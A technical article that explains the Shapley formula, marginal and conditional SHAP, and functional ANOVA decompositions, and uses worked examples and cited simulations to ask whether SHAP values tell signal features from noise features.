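# Do SHAP values separate signal features from noise features? Theory and simulation evidence

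## What does it mean for SHAP to separate signal from noise?

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, is a method for explaining the predictions of machine learning models. For each prediction, it gives every input a positive or negative number, and these numbers add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, building on Lloyd Shapley's rule from the early 1950s for dividing the gains of a cooperative game. Many people use SHAP to learn about the outcome itself as well as the model. They rank the inputs by the size of their SHAP values and treat those at the top as the ones that matter for the outcome. This works only if inputs with no bearing on the outcome get small or zero values.

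In a table with one row per patient, the features, $X_1, \dots, X_p$, are the columns that a model may use, such as age and blood pressure, and the outcome, $Y$, is the column to predict, such as later illness. The data-generating process is the probability law that produces both. It is unknown for real patients, but in a simulation the experimenter specifies it and can check an explanation against it. The part that matters most for prediction is the regression function, $\mu_0(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$, which is the true average outcome among cases with feature values $x$. A learning algorithm has no access to $\mu_0$, so it uses a finite sample to produce a fitted model, $\hat f$, which is the function that SHAP normally explains.

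### The Shapley formula

Shapley's setting has players who can form coalitions, and a value function $v(S)$ that gives the payoff of each coalition $S$. In SHAP the features are the players, and $v(S)$ is the model's prediction given only the features in $S$. The SHAP value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,p\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

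The term in brackets is the change in the prediction when feature $j$ is added to the subset $S$. The fraction in front is a weight, and the weights sum to one, so $\phi_j$ is a weighted average of these changes. If the features are revealed one at a time in random order, the weight of $S$ is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) gives the formula for three features. Feature 1 gets one third of the change it makes when it comes first, one sixth of the change after feature 2 alone, one sixth of the change after feature 3 alone, and one third of the change when it comes last. Shapley proved that only this division meets a short list of fairness conditions.

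Averaging over orders matters when features interact. Let two features be independent fair coin flips, scored 0 or 1, and let the model output 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The average prediction is 0.5. For the input (1, 0) the prediction is 1, so the two SHAP values must sum to 0.5. Knowing one coin leaves the expected output at 0.5, so the feature revealed first contributes 0 and the feature revealed second contributes 0.5. Averaged over the two possible orders, each feature's SHAP value is 0.25.

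### Removing a feature

Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so "given only the features in $S$" needs a definition. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) describes the usual method, which takes each feature's value from one of two rows of data. The target row $(t_1, t_2, t_3)$ is the case to explain, and the baseline row $(b_1, b_2, b_3)$ supplies the values for features outside $S$. To evaluate the subset $\{1\}$, the software feeds the model the synthetic row $(t_1, b_2, b_3)$. It repeats this with many baseline rows and averages the predictions.

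SHAP has two versions, which differ in how they choose the stand-ins. Marginal SHAP, also called interventional, draws the unknown features from their own distribution and ignores the known ones. Conditional SHAP, also called observational, draws them from their distribution given the known ones. Suppose a model uses height and weight, and we want to explain its prediction for a man two metres tall. When his weight is treated as unknown, marginal SHAP averages the model's predictions over the weights of everybody in the data, including people half his size, while conditional SHAP averages them over the weights of people two metres tall.

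Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional expectation and offered the marginal expectation as an approximation that holds if the features are independent. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, note that the marginal version now dominates and that the most common open-source packages compute it. The two versions agree when the features are independent, and most disputes about SHAP arise in cases where they differ.

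A linear model makes the arithmetic visible. If $f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$, the marginal SHAP value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - E[X_j]),$$

the coefficient times the distance of the feature from its mean. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ with features of mean zero. At the point (1, 1, 1) the third feature gets $3 \times (1 - 0) = 3$, and the three values 1, 2 and 3 add up to the prediction of 6. As Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, point out, the formula holds for marginal SHAP in general but for conditional SHAP only if the features are independent. The base value, from which the contributions count, is the average prediction $\beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j E[X_j]$. (Lundberg and Lee's original statement gives the intercept alone, which is right for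 features of mean zero. Aas and colleagues give the full form.)

Each of these values is local, meaning it belongs to one case. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) combines the local values from a whole dataset to describe the model, and the usual one-number summary for a feature is its mean absolute SHAP, $E|\phi_j(X)|$. The absolute value is necessary because in a linear model the plain average of $\beta_j(X_j - E[X_j])$ is zero for every feature, however large its coefficient. For a feature with a standard normal distribution and a coefficient of 3, mean absolute SHAP is about 2.4. But taking absolute values also stops positive and negative errors from canceling, so small errors about a useless feature can only push its score above zero.

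### Signal, noise and the cases in between

A signal feature is one that the regression function depends on. A noise feature, or irrelevant feature, is one that the regression function does not depend on once the other features are known. A pure noise feature is also independent of all the other features, like a column of random numbers added to the table. A proxy is a noise feature correlated with a signal feature. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, give a simple example in which $Y = X_1$ and $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus a little measurement error. $X_2$ alone predicts $Y$ very well, but it adds nothing once $X_1$ is known.

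A suppressor has no relation to the outcome by itself, yet the best predictor uses it to cancel noise in another feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the outcome is a signal $z$, equal to $+1$ or $-1$. The first feature is $x_1 = z + \eta$, where $\eta$ is a disturbance, and the second is the disturbance alone, $x_2 = \eta$. On its own, $x_2$ is no help in predicting $z$, but $x_1 - x_2 = z$, so the best model gives $x_2$ a weight of $-1$. With $z = 1$, $\eta = 0.5$ and a disturbance that averages zero, marginal SHAP assigns $1.5$ to $x_1$ and $-0.5$ to $x_2$. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a more everyday example. A disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but blood pressure drifts upward with age, so a good model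 needs the patient's age to determine whether a reading is high.

| Feature | Role in the regression function? | Associated with the outcome by itself? | Used by a fitted model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signal feature | Yes | Yes | Normally |
| One of two coins whose mismatch is the outcome | Yes | No | Yes, if the model can represent the interaction |
| Suppressor | Yes | No | Yes, if the model predicts well |
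| Proxy | No | Yes | Often, beside the signal feature or in its place |
| Pure noise feature | No | No | Sometimes, by an accident of the sample |

People use "irrelevant" for a "no" in any of the three columns, and the columns disagree. Haufe and colleagues use the middle column. They hold that a non-zero importance should imply a statistical association between the feature and the outcome, and they criticize both versions of SHAP for crediting suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) also requires such an association before calling a feature important. This matters in practice because a doctor who reads that age is important will probably conclude that older patients get the disease more often, which is false in the example above. But deleting age would make the predictions worse, so it is odd to call age irrelevant. The coin example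 shows that the middle column would also exclude features that jointly determine the outcome. By the regression-function definition, a suppressor is a signal feature, so SHAP is right to credit it, but it would be wrong to read that credit as an association. Ewald and colleagues make the general point that no importance score can give information about more than one of these types of association at once.

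The third column is also distinct, because a model can leave out a feature that matters. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality on 25,535 participants in a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Marginal SHAP gives body mass index a value of exactly zero because the model doesn't use it. Conditional SHAP gives it a nonzero value because it carries information about the features the model does use. Neither result shows whether body mass index belongs in the regression function.

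A feature that changes the spread of the outcome but not its average is a noise feature by the definition above, even though the outcome depends on it. If two columns are exact copies, the regression function can be written with either, so neither is strictly needed. Turney's *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features* restates a vocabulary from 1994 that handles such redundancy. A strongly relevant feature carries information that no other feature supplies, a weakly relevant one is informative only alongside some subset of the others, and an irrelevant one is neither. Exact copies are weakly relevant, and so are proxies, so "irrelevant" in this older sense covers fewer features than "noise feature".

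### Where error can enter

A reported SHAP value can differ from the SHAP value of the true regression function because the fitted model differs from that function and because the software only approximates the fitted model's SHAP values. Suppose the regression function is $\mu_0(x) = 2x_1$, with two independent standard normal features, so that $x_2$ is pure noise and its true SHAP value is zero everywhere. A least-squares fit to 400 rows, with outcome noise of standard deviation 1, will typically estimate the coefficient of $x_2$ with an error of about 0.05. If the estimate is 0.05, the marginal SHAP value of $x_2$ in the fitted model is also 0.05 for a case with $x_2 = 1$. The software has to estimate the mean of $x_2$ from baseline rows, and if it uses a hundred rows that average 0.1, it reports $0.05 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.045$. This is close to the fitted model's value of 0.05, but the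 true value is zero.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, formalize the same split for global importance scores. They divide the total error into model error, which is the population importance minus the fitted model's importance, and estimation error, which is the fitted model's importance minus its computed estimate. Model error includes both the limits of the learning method and chance variation in the training sample. Their simulations measure only the total error, so a poor score could come from either part.

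Computation introduces more error for non-linear models than in the example. The formula runs over every subset of features, and Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at around ten features. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose approximation, samples subsets and estimates each $v(S)$ by averaging the model's output over sampled training rows. More computing time reduces the sampling error but does not correct a model that has learned the wrong function.

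Whether SHAP describes the fitted model correctly is a separate question from whether that description also holds for the process behind the data. Ewald and colleagues note that SHAP summary scores refer only to the prediction function and do not use the true outcomes, so an accurate description of the model may not be accurate for the process. Whitehouse and colleagues avoid this gap by defining the Shapley values with $\mu_0$ itself and using the fitted model only to estimate them.

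Chen and colleagues tie the two questions to the choice between the two versions of SHAP. A rejected loan applicant needs an explanation of the bank's model. In their test on a model of loan defaults, they reset each applicant's features to the average in the order that SHAP ranked them. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. For biology, they took real gene-expression data with 1,000 genes, made 40 of them the causes of a simulated drug response, and fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Here conditional SHAP found more of the 40 causal genes at every depth of the ranking. But the lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and marginal SHAP also did better when they replaced the lasso with a model that spreads its weight over the group. Much of the problem therefore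 came from the lasso. Conditional SHAP can give credit to a signal gene that the model dropped, but it can also give credit to a proxy in the same way, so this result doesn't establish that it is the right version for finding signal.

### Three meanings of separation

In the strictest sense, SHAP separates signal from noise if every noise feature gets a value of exactly zero and every signal feature gets a nonzero value. Theorems about functions can settle whether this is possible in principle, and the answer depends on the value function. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give a case where it fails even though the regression function is fully known. The outcome is the product of two independent features, $Z$ and $W$, plus random error, and a third feature, $Q$, is a proxy for $Z$. A Shapley score built on conditional expectations gives $Q$ positive credit because $Q$ helps predict the product when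 $W$ is available and $Z$ is not. They state that this is not an error, because the score is meant to share credit among features with overlapping information. A fitted model can also give a noise feature a small nonzero value, such as 0.05, and tree models can pick up noise features in other ways.

A weaker requirement is that every signal feature has a larger mean absolute SHAP value than every noise feature. Noise features can then have small non-zero scores. Simulations can test this because the signal features are known, and SHAP can do badly. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated 600 cases with 1,000 features, ten of them signal, and fitted boosted trees. In a single run, signal features took the first four places, but four other signal features scored zero, including the one built to have the strongest signal. Presumably the trees made little or no use of that feature,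 in which case SHAP described the model correctly but not the process that generated the data. Even a perfect ranking doesn't show how many of the top features are signal. When Yasenov and Adams-Cohen test whether a method finds the right features, they select as many features as there are signal features in the simulation, but an analyst with real data doesn't know that number.

A valid statistical test would separate signal from noise even when the scores are estimated with error, and would mistake a noise feature for signal no more than, say, 5% of the time. Such a test requires a theory of how estimated SHAP importance varies from sample to sample, and that theory is recent. Whitehouse and colleagues construct confidence intervals for powers of the marginal SHAP values of the regression function, including mean absolute SHAP, which needs smoothing because the absolute value has a kink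 at zero. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) provides intervals for a conditional importance score, which divides up a model's predictive performance instead of its individual predictions. For mean absolute SHAP, an interval is easier to construct for a feature with a clearly positive score than for a noise feature whose true score is zero, because the kink is at zero.

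## How are SHAP values built from the parts of a function?

Any function of several features is a sum of components, one for each subset of the features. The component for the empty subset is a constant, those for single features are called main effects, and those for larger subsets are called interactions. A SHAP value is a weighted sum of these components, so they determine exactly what value a noise feature receives. They also explain why features that matter only in combination can score low.

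### Three features, step by step

As before, $v(S)$ is the model's prediction for one case when only the features in $S$ are known. With nothing known, the prediction is the average, and this is the constant component. The main effect of feature 1 is the change that comes from learning its value. The interaction of features 1 and 2 is what remains of $v(\{1,2\})$ after subtracting the constant and both main effects, and the three-way interaction is whatever is left at the end. Writing $v_{12}$ for $v(\{1,2\})$, and so on, this gives

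$$\begin{aligned}
f_\varnothing &= v_\varnothing \\
f_1 &= v_1 - v_\varnothing \\
f_{12} &= v_{12} - v_1 - v_2 + v_\varnothing \\
f_{123} &= v_{123} - v_{12} - v_{13} - v_{23} + v_1 + v_2 + v_3 - v_\varnothing
\end{aligned}$$

and the other main effects and pairs follow the same pattern. By construction, $v(S)$ is the sum of all the components whose features lie inside $S$. With all three features known, the eight components add up to the prediction itself.

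The Shapley formula needs the change in $v$ when feature 1 joins each subset of the other two. If feature 1 comes first, the change is $f_1$. After feature 2 it is $f_1 + f_{12}$, after feature 3 it is $f_1 + f_{13}$, and after both it is $f_1 + f_{12} + f_{13} + f_{123}$. Applying the three-feature weights from the previous section gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac13 f_1 + \tfrac16 (f_1 + f_{12}) + \tfrac16 (f_1 + f_{13}) + \tfrac13 (f_1 + f_{12} + f_{13} + f_{123}) = f_1 + \tfrac12 (f_{12} + f_{13}) + \tfrac13 f_{123}.$$

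Feature 1 keeps the whole of its main effect, half of each pairwise interaction and a third of the three-way interaction. Herren and colleagues work through this calculation and give the general rule for any number of features:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \ni j} \frac{f_S}{|S|}.$$

SHAP divides each component $f_S$ equally among the features in $S$. If the features appear in random order, $f_S$ enters the prediction only when the last member of $S$ appears. Each member is equally likely to be last, so on average each gets $1/|S|$ of the component. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) traces this rule to a 1997 paper on cooperative games and lists three later papers that rediscovered versions of it.

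The two-coin example from the previous section is a simple check. If each coin's sides are coded as $+1$ and $-1$, the model that outputs 1 for a mismatch is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 x_1 x_2$. It has a constant of 0.5, no main effects and one interaction. For a mismatch the interaction equals 0.5, so each coin gets a SHAP value of 0.25, as before.

### Dividends and functional ANOVA

The derivation does not depend on how the features are distributed, and it works for any rule that assigns a number to each subset, including the payoffs of a game. Game theorists call the components Harsanyi dividends, after John Harsanyi, who used them in 1963. A dividend is what a coalition produces beyond the total dividends of the smaller coalitions inside it. Marginal SHAP and conditional SHAP both have such a decomposition, even when the features are dependent, although their dividends generally differ.

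Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which goes back to a 1948 paper by Wassily Hoeffding, requires more of the components. They must be uncorrelated with each other, so that the variance of the function splits into a separate amount for each subset. The dividends have this property if the features are independent. In that case, averaging an interaction over any one of its features, with the others held fixed, gives zero. For the pair, averaging $v_{12} - v_1 - v_2 + v_\varnothing$ over $x_2$ gives $v_1 - v_1 - v_\varnothing + v_\varnothing = 0$. Now take two different subsets $S$ and $T$. One of them contains a feature that the other lacks, and averaging over that feature first makes the average of the product zero:

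$$E[f_S\, f_T] = 0 \quad \text{for } S \neq T.$$

Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) call this mutual orthogonality in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) notes that it follows from independence and generally fails when features are correlated.

The two decompositions are easy to confuse because their formulas look the same, and Herren and colleagues confused them in earlier versions of their paper. In a footnote added in the August 2026 revision, they explain that the dividend decomposition always holds, while the functional ANOVA reading assumes independent features. In the acknowledgements, they credit the first author's use of the AI model Claude with revealing the connection. They also point out that the real features need not be independent, as long as the expectations use a product distribution,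 which draws each feature independently.

Marginal SHAP usually takes all the unknown features from the same baseline row, which preserves the correlations among them. Its components can therefore differ from functional ANOVA effects, as an example from *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2022) shows. The function is $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, and the features have mean zero, variance one and a correlation of 0.3, so the average prediction is 0.6. When only $x_1$ is known, marginal averaging predicts $x_1$, so the main effect of $x_1$ is $x_1 - 0.6$. This effect averages $-0.6$, whereas a functional ANOVA effect would average zero. The interaction is $2x_1x_2 + 0.6$. These components are valid dividends and add up to the function, but their variances don't add up to the function's variance.

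In the same example, components can cancel. At the point $(1, -0.7)$, the main effect of feature 1 is $0.4$ and its half of the interaction is $-0.4$, so its SHAP value is zero even though the function uses the feature. A SHAP value of zero in a single row is therefore weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant.

Hiabu and colleagues prove that exactly one decomposition satisfies the constraint that matches marginal SHAP. Its main effects are the partial dependence curves (the model's average prediction as one feature varies), shifted by the constant. With many features there are far too many components to compute, but tree models require fewer calculations because each tree uses only a few features. In a two-tree model where one tree uses features 1 and 2 and the other uses features 3, 4 and 5, the calculation needs 10 averages instead of 31.

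### What a noise feature receives

Let the features be independent and equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the true regression function be $\mu_0(x) = 2x_1 + x_1x_2$, which has one main effect, $2x_1$, and one interaction, $x_1x_2$. Feature 3 is noise. Suppose a learning algorithm recovers both terms perfectly but also adds a small spurious interaction, so the fitted model is $\hat f(x) = 2x_1 + x_1x_2 + 0.1\,x_2x_3$. The equal-sharing rule gives the SHAP values directly.

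| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP value in the regression function | $2x_1 + 0.5\,x_1x_2$ | $0.5\,x_1x_2$ | $0$ |
| SHAP value in the fitted model | $2x_1 + 0.5\,x_1x_2$ | $0.5\,x_1x_2 + 0.05\,x_2x_3$ | $0.05\,x_2x_3$ |
| Mean absolute SHAP in the fitted model | 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

At the point (1, 1, 1), the regression function equals 3, and the SHAP values of the three features are 2.5, 0.5 and 0. The fitted model gives 3.1, with SHAP values of 2.5, 0.55 and 0.05. The extra 0.1 comes from the spurious term, which is split equally between feature 2 and the noise feature.

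A general result follows from orthogonality. Squaring $\phi_j = \sum_{S \ni j} f_S/|S|$ produces the square of each component plus products of different components. If the features are independent, all of those products average zero. Each component also has mean zero, so its average square is its variance, and

$$E[\phi_j(X)^2] = \sum_{S \ni j} \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f_S)}{|S|^2}.$$

For feature 3 in the fitted model, this is $0.01/4 = 0.0025$, the square of 0.05. For feature 1, it is $4 + 1/4 = 4.25$. The SHAP value of feature 1 can have size 2.5 or 1.5, and the average of $2.5^2$ and $1.5^2$ is also 4.25.

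No term on the right can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every component that contains feature $j$ is zero, which means that the function doesn't depend on that feature. Components may cancel in a particular row, but not in every row. Mean absolute SHAP is zero in the same cases, because both averages are zero only if the SHAP value is zero in essentially every row. So when the features are independent, mean absolute SHAP for the true regression function is zero for every noise feature and positive for every signal feature.

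The same identity rules out strict separation for any fitted model that uses a noise feature. The noise feature then has at least one non-zero component, so its score must be positive. Fitted models easily acquire such components, and trees do so through their choice of splits. The identity does not show how large these spurious components will be in a given sample, which an analyst would need to know before discarding every feature with a small SHAP value.

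Estimation error can add components that the function doesn't have. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with a checkerboard function, which outputs 0 or 1 depending on the square that a point falls in. The function consists of a single interaction among all the features that define the board. They estimated each $v(S)$ from between 100 and 1,000,000 sampled points. With too few samples, the estimates included spurious lower-order effects, which disappeared as the sample grew for a board with three features. With seven features, they could detect the interaction reliably, but estimating it precisely would have taken prohibitively many samples.

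### Interaction dilution

Equal sharing puts features that act together at a disadvantage. With the same kind of $+1$ and $-1$ features, let

$$f(x) = x_1x_2x_3 + 0.4\,x_4.$$

The three-feature interaction has variance 1 and the fourth feature's main effect has variance 0.16, so the interaction accounts for 86% of the total variance. But SHAP divides the interaction equally among its three features, which gives each a mean absolute SHAP value of 1/3. The fourth feature has a value of 0.4, so it ranks first.

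Mean squared SHAP has the same problem, but worse, because it divides the variance of a component by $|S|^2$, the square of the number of features in it. A Shapley value that Art Owen proposed in 2014 splits the variance of each interaction equally among its features, so it divides by $|S|$ instead (*Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance*, 2024). For independent features, the variances of the components add up to the variance of the function (Owen and Prieur, *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, 2016), so Owen's shares do too. A fourth option adds up the full variance of every component that contains the feature. This total is the variance that remains when all the other features are known.

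| Score | Each of features 1 to 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Mean squared SHAP | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Owen's share of the variance | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Variance of all components with the feature | 1.00 | 0.16 |

Only the two SHAP scores rank feature 4 first. Mean squared SHAP sums to 0.49 over the four features, less than half of the function's variance of 1.16. The entire difference comes from the interaction.

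Dilution preserves strict separation for the true function, since a third is still more than zero, but it makes ranking less reliable once the fitted model contains spurious terms. A product of five such features gives each of them a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.2. A noise feature with a spurious main effect of 0.25 would rank above all five, although its component has a sixteenth of the product's variance.

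The severity of dilution also depends on the distribution of the features. If two features are fair coins scored 0 or 1, their product $x_1x_2$ is no longer a pure interaction. Knowing that one coin is 1 raises the expected product from 0.25 to 0.5, so each coin has a main effect, which is credited to that coin alone. Together, the two main effects account for two thirds of the variance.

Mean absolute SHAP has another weakness: a feature's components can partly cancel before the absolute value is taken. Hiabu and colleagues fitted boosted trees to the function $x_1 + x_3 + x_2x_3 - 2x_2x_3x_4$. Features 1 and 3 had equal SHAP importance, although they have the same main effect and feature 3 also takes part in two interactions. If the features are independent and take the values $+1$ and $-1$, the mean absolute SHAP values for the function itself are 1 for feature 1 and about 1.08 for feature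 3. Adding up the absolute sizes of feature 3's shares instead gives $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac23$, or about 2.17. Hiabu and colleagues suggest a score of this kind, or a separate score for each component, but acknowledge that no axioms support it yet. Mean squared SHAP gives 1 for feature 1 and 1.69 for feature 3, because the components are orthogonal and the cancellation averages out.

Whether this matters in practice depends on how much of a model consists of interactions. In a boosted-tree model of bicycle rentals, Hiabu and colleagues found that whether a day was a working day had no main effect but interacted strongly with the hour, since working days bring more rentals in the morning and fewer around noon and at night. When Ko (2025), in *STRIDE*, removed the most influential pairwise interaction from a random forest that predicts Californian house prices, the share of test-data variance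 explained fell by a modest 0.023. Ferrere and colleagues reconstructed the predictions of several types of model on six common datasets using only main effects and pairwise interactions, and recovered more than 80% of the variance every time. But in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026), main effects explain only 0.3% of the variance of a model that classifies poker hands, which makes sense because the value of a hand depends on how the cards combine.

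### Additive models and n-Shapley values

A generalized additive model (GAM) is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, so it has no interactions for SHAP to divide among features. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that marginal SHAP recovers these curves exactly, apart from a constant shift, however strongly the features depend on each other. A feature therefore has a SHAP value of zero in every row exactly when its curve is flat. Bordt and von Luxburg also tested the standard software by training a GAM on a public travel dataset and computing Kernel SHAP values. For the feature they plotted, the values lay almost exactly on the model's own curve.

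Conditional SHAP has the same guarantee only if the features are independent. Their counterexample is the function $x_1 + x_2$, where the features are normal with mean zero, variance one and correlation $\rho$. Knowing $x_1$ changes the expected value of $x_2$ to $\rho x_1$, so the main effect of feature 1 becomes $(1+\rho)x_1$. The two main effects now add up to too much, and an interaction of $-\rho(x_1 + x_2)$ has to correct for it. The result is

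$$\phi_1 = \left(1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\right)x_1 - \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,x_2.$$

At the point (1, 0) with $\rho = 0.8$, conditional SHAP gives 1.4 to feature 1 and $-0.4$ to feature 2. Marginal SHAP gives them 1 and 0, which matches the model's formula.

For models with interactions, Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which assign numbers to groups of up to $n$ features. Ordinary SHAP values are the case $n = 1$. With $n = 2$, pairs also get their own values, and with $n$ equal to the number of features, the values are the complete set of components. If a model has no interactions among more than $n$ features, its marginal n-Shapley values equal its components. For $x_1x_2x_3 + 0.4\,x_4$, the 3-Shapley values would include a three-way interaction of size 1 and a main effect of size 0.4, with no dilution. But twenty features have 1,350 main effects, pairs and triples, and Bordt and von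 Luxburg compute the values by going through every subset of the features, which limits the method to small problems.

They also compared the amount of interaction in different classifiers with their accuracy. GAMs were fairly accurate compared with more complicated models. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training cases, had a very high degree of interaction but tended to be less accurate than the GAM. So a fitted model can contain many interactions that don't improve its accuracy, and finding an interaction in the model is not good evidence that it exists in the data-generating process. Hiabu and colleagues also caution that a method that estimates the regression function well may still estimate its individual components badly.

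*INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) extends the connection between SHAP and additive models to conditional SHAP with correlated features. Enouen and Liu distinguish two kinds of interaction by the sign of the covariance between the interaction component and the whole function. The covariance is positive for synergy, where features have a joint effect that they don't have separately, and negative for redundancy, where they carry overlapping information. The interaction of $-\rho(x_1 + x_2)$ above is a redundancy if $\rho$ is positive. SHAP values mix both kinds into the scores of single features, and they prove that SHAP values can be used to settle every hypothesis about a class of functions only if the class has no interactions. Their method, InstaSHAP, trains an additive model on inputs with some features hidden, so that the model produces SHAP values in a single pass.

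Enouen and Liu also propose a practical test: train a GAM on the same data as the black-box model. If the GAM is as accurate, they consider SHAP explanations generally trustworthy, and if it is less accurate, they call for caution. This is a simple way to detect synergy, but it can miss redundancy. A GAM fits $x_1 + x_2$ perfectly, yet conditional SHAP still mixes the two features when they are correlated. This is consistent with Enouen and Liu's own proof that some additive models have interactions in the conditional sense when features are correlated. The test also can't show whether a feature that the model uses is signal or noise.

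### Dependent and categorical inputs

Charles Stone in 1994 and Giles Hooker in 2007 extended functional ANOVA to dependent features by requiring only that each component be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own features. For example, the interaction $f_{12}$ must be uncorrelated with any function of $x_1$ alone or $x_2$ alone, but the main effects $f_1$ and $f_2$ may be correlated with each other. The mean-square identity no longer holds in general, because $f_{12}$ and $f_{13}$ both contribute to $\phi_1$ and may be correlated.

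Strict separation still holds, however, if SHAP-like values are computed by splitting each of these components equally among its features. Ferrere and colleagues' *Generalized Functional ANOVA* assumes continuous features on a bounded range, with a joint density that is bounded and never close to zero. Under these conditions, each function has only one decomposition that meets the requirements. If a function doesn't depend on feature $j$, its decomposition over the other features meets them, so every component with $j$ is zero. Conversely, if the shares of feature $j$ add up to zero everywhere, they form a decomposition of the zero function. The only such decomposition has all components equal to zero, so every component with $j$ is zero. The values are therefore zero everywhere for a proxy but not for a signal feature, even when the two are correlated. As before, this applies to the true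 regression function, and a proxy will still receive credit in a fitted model that uses it.

The components have been hard to compute. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) addresses this for tree ensembles. Ferrere and colleagues give an explicit set of building blocks for any model, made of polynomials divided by the density of the features involved. This leaves only the coefficients to estimate, which they do by least squares. They tested the approach on a function of two features, with an irrelevant third feature correlated with both. The third feature's theoretical component is zero, and Kernel SHAP, TreeSHAP (the version of SHAP for tree models), TreeHFD and two kinds of additive model all gave it a contribution near zero. But the density they chose keeps every pairwise correlation below one third, so this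 is a mild test of how the methods treat proxies. They leave the statistical error of their estimator for later work.

For categorical features, the *Exact Functional ANOVA* paper gives a closed-form solution. Each building block is a pattern of $+1$, $-1$ and 0 over the categories, divided by the probability of the categories involved, and the coefficients solve a system of linear equations. Computing the complete decomposition and the Shapley values took half a second for a dataset with 1,728 possible combinations of categories and 54 seconds for one with 12,960. The features in both datasets are independent, so the results should agree with SHAP, and they were close to the Kernel SHAP estimates.

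With many features, most combinations never occur and the full calculation is infeasible. The approximation keeps a limited number of building blocks and, in the poker example, divides the unexplained remainder of each prediction equally among all the features. This preserves the total, but it would also give a share to a pure noise feature.

When some combinations of feature values never occur, the decomposition is also no longer unique. In one of their tests, three independent features, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_4$, each take the values 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability, $X_3$ is an exact copy of $X_2$, and $X_5$ is constant. The function is the sign of $X_1 - X_2 + 0.5X_3$. The main effect of $X_1$ has a variance of 0.518, while the main effect of $X_2$ and the interaction of $X_1$ and $X_2$ each have a variance of 0.074. Every component with $X_4$ is exactly zero, which is correct because the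 function doesn't use $X_4$. The components with $X_3$ are also zero, although $X_3$ appears in the formula. The algorithm goes through the features in order and skips any building block that adds nothing new, so it assigns the pair's whole effect to $X_2$. If the two columns changed places, it would assign that effect to $X_3$.

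## Does an irrelevant feature always get zero, and does zero mean irrelevant?

For a known function, marginal SHAP gives zero to every feature the function does not use. But a feature can also have a SHAP value of zero in every row of the data even though the predictions for those rows depend on it. Neither result is due to sampling error, because the function is fixed and the averages are exact.

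### The axioms and the uniqueness theorem

Shapley's theorem is about rules that turn a value function $v$ into one number for each player. It has four conditions, usually called axioms:

- Efficiency: the numbers add up to the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two players get the same number if they always make the same difference to a coalition that contains neither of them.
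- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, each player's number is the sum of that player's numbers in the two.
- Null player: a player who never makes a difference to any coalition gets zero.

The Shapley formula is the only rule that meets all four.

Lundberg and Lee use a list of three properties instead. Local accuracy is efficiency applied to a prediction: the base value plus the SHAP values equals the model's output. Missingness gives zero to a feature that is absent from the input. It sounds like the null-player axiom but is much weaker, because an ordinary row has no absent features. The last property is monotonicity, which they call "consistency", although it has nothing to do with sample size. If a model changes so that feature $j$ adds at least as much as before to every subset $S$ of the other features, its SHAP value must not fall:

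$$v'(S\cup\{j\})-v'(S)\;\ge\; v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\ \text{ for all } S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \phi_j(v')\ge\phi_j(v).$$

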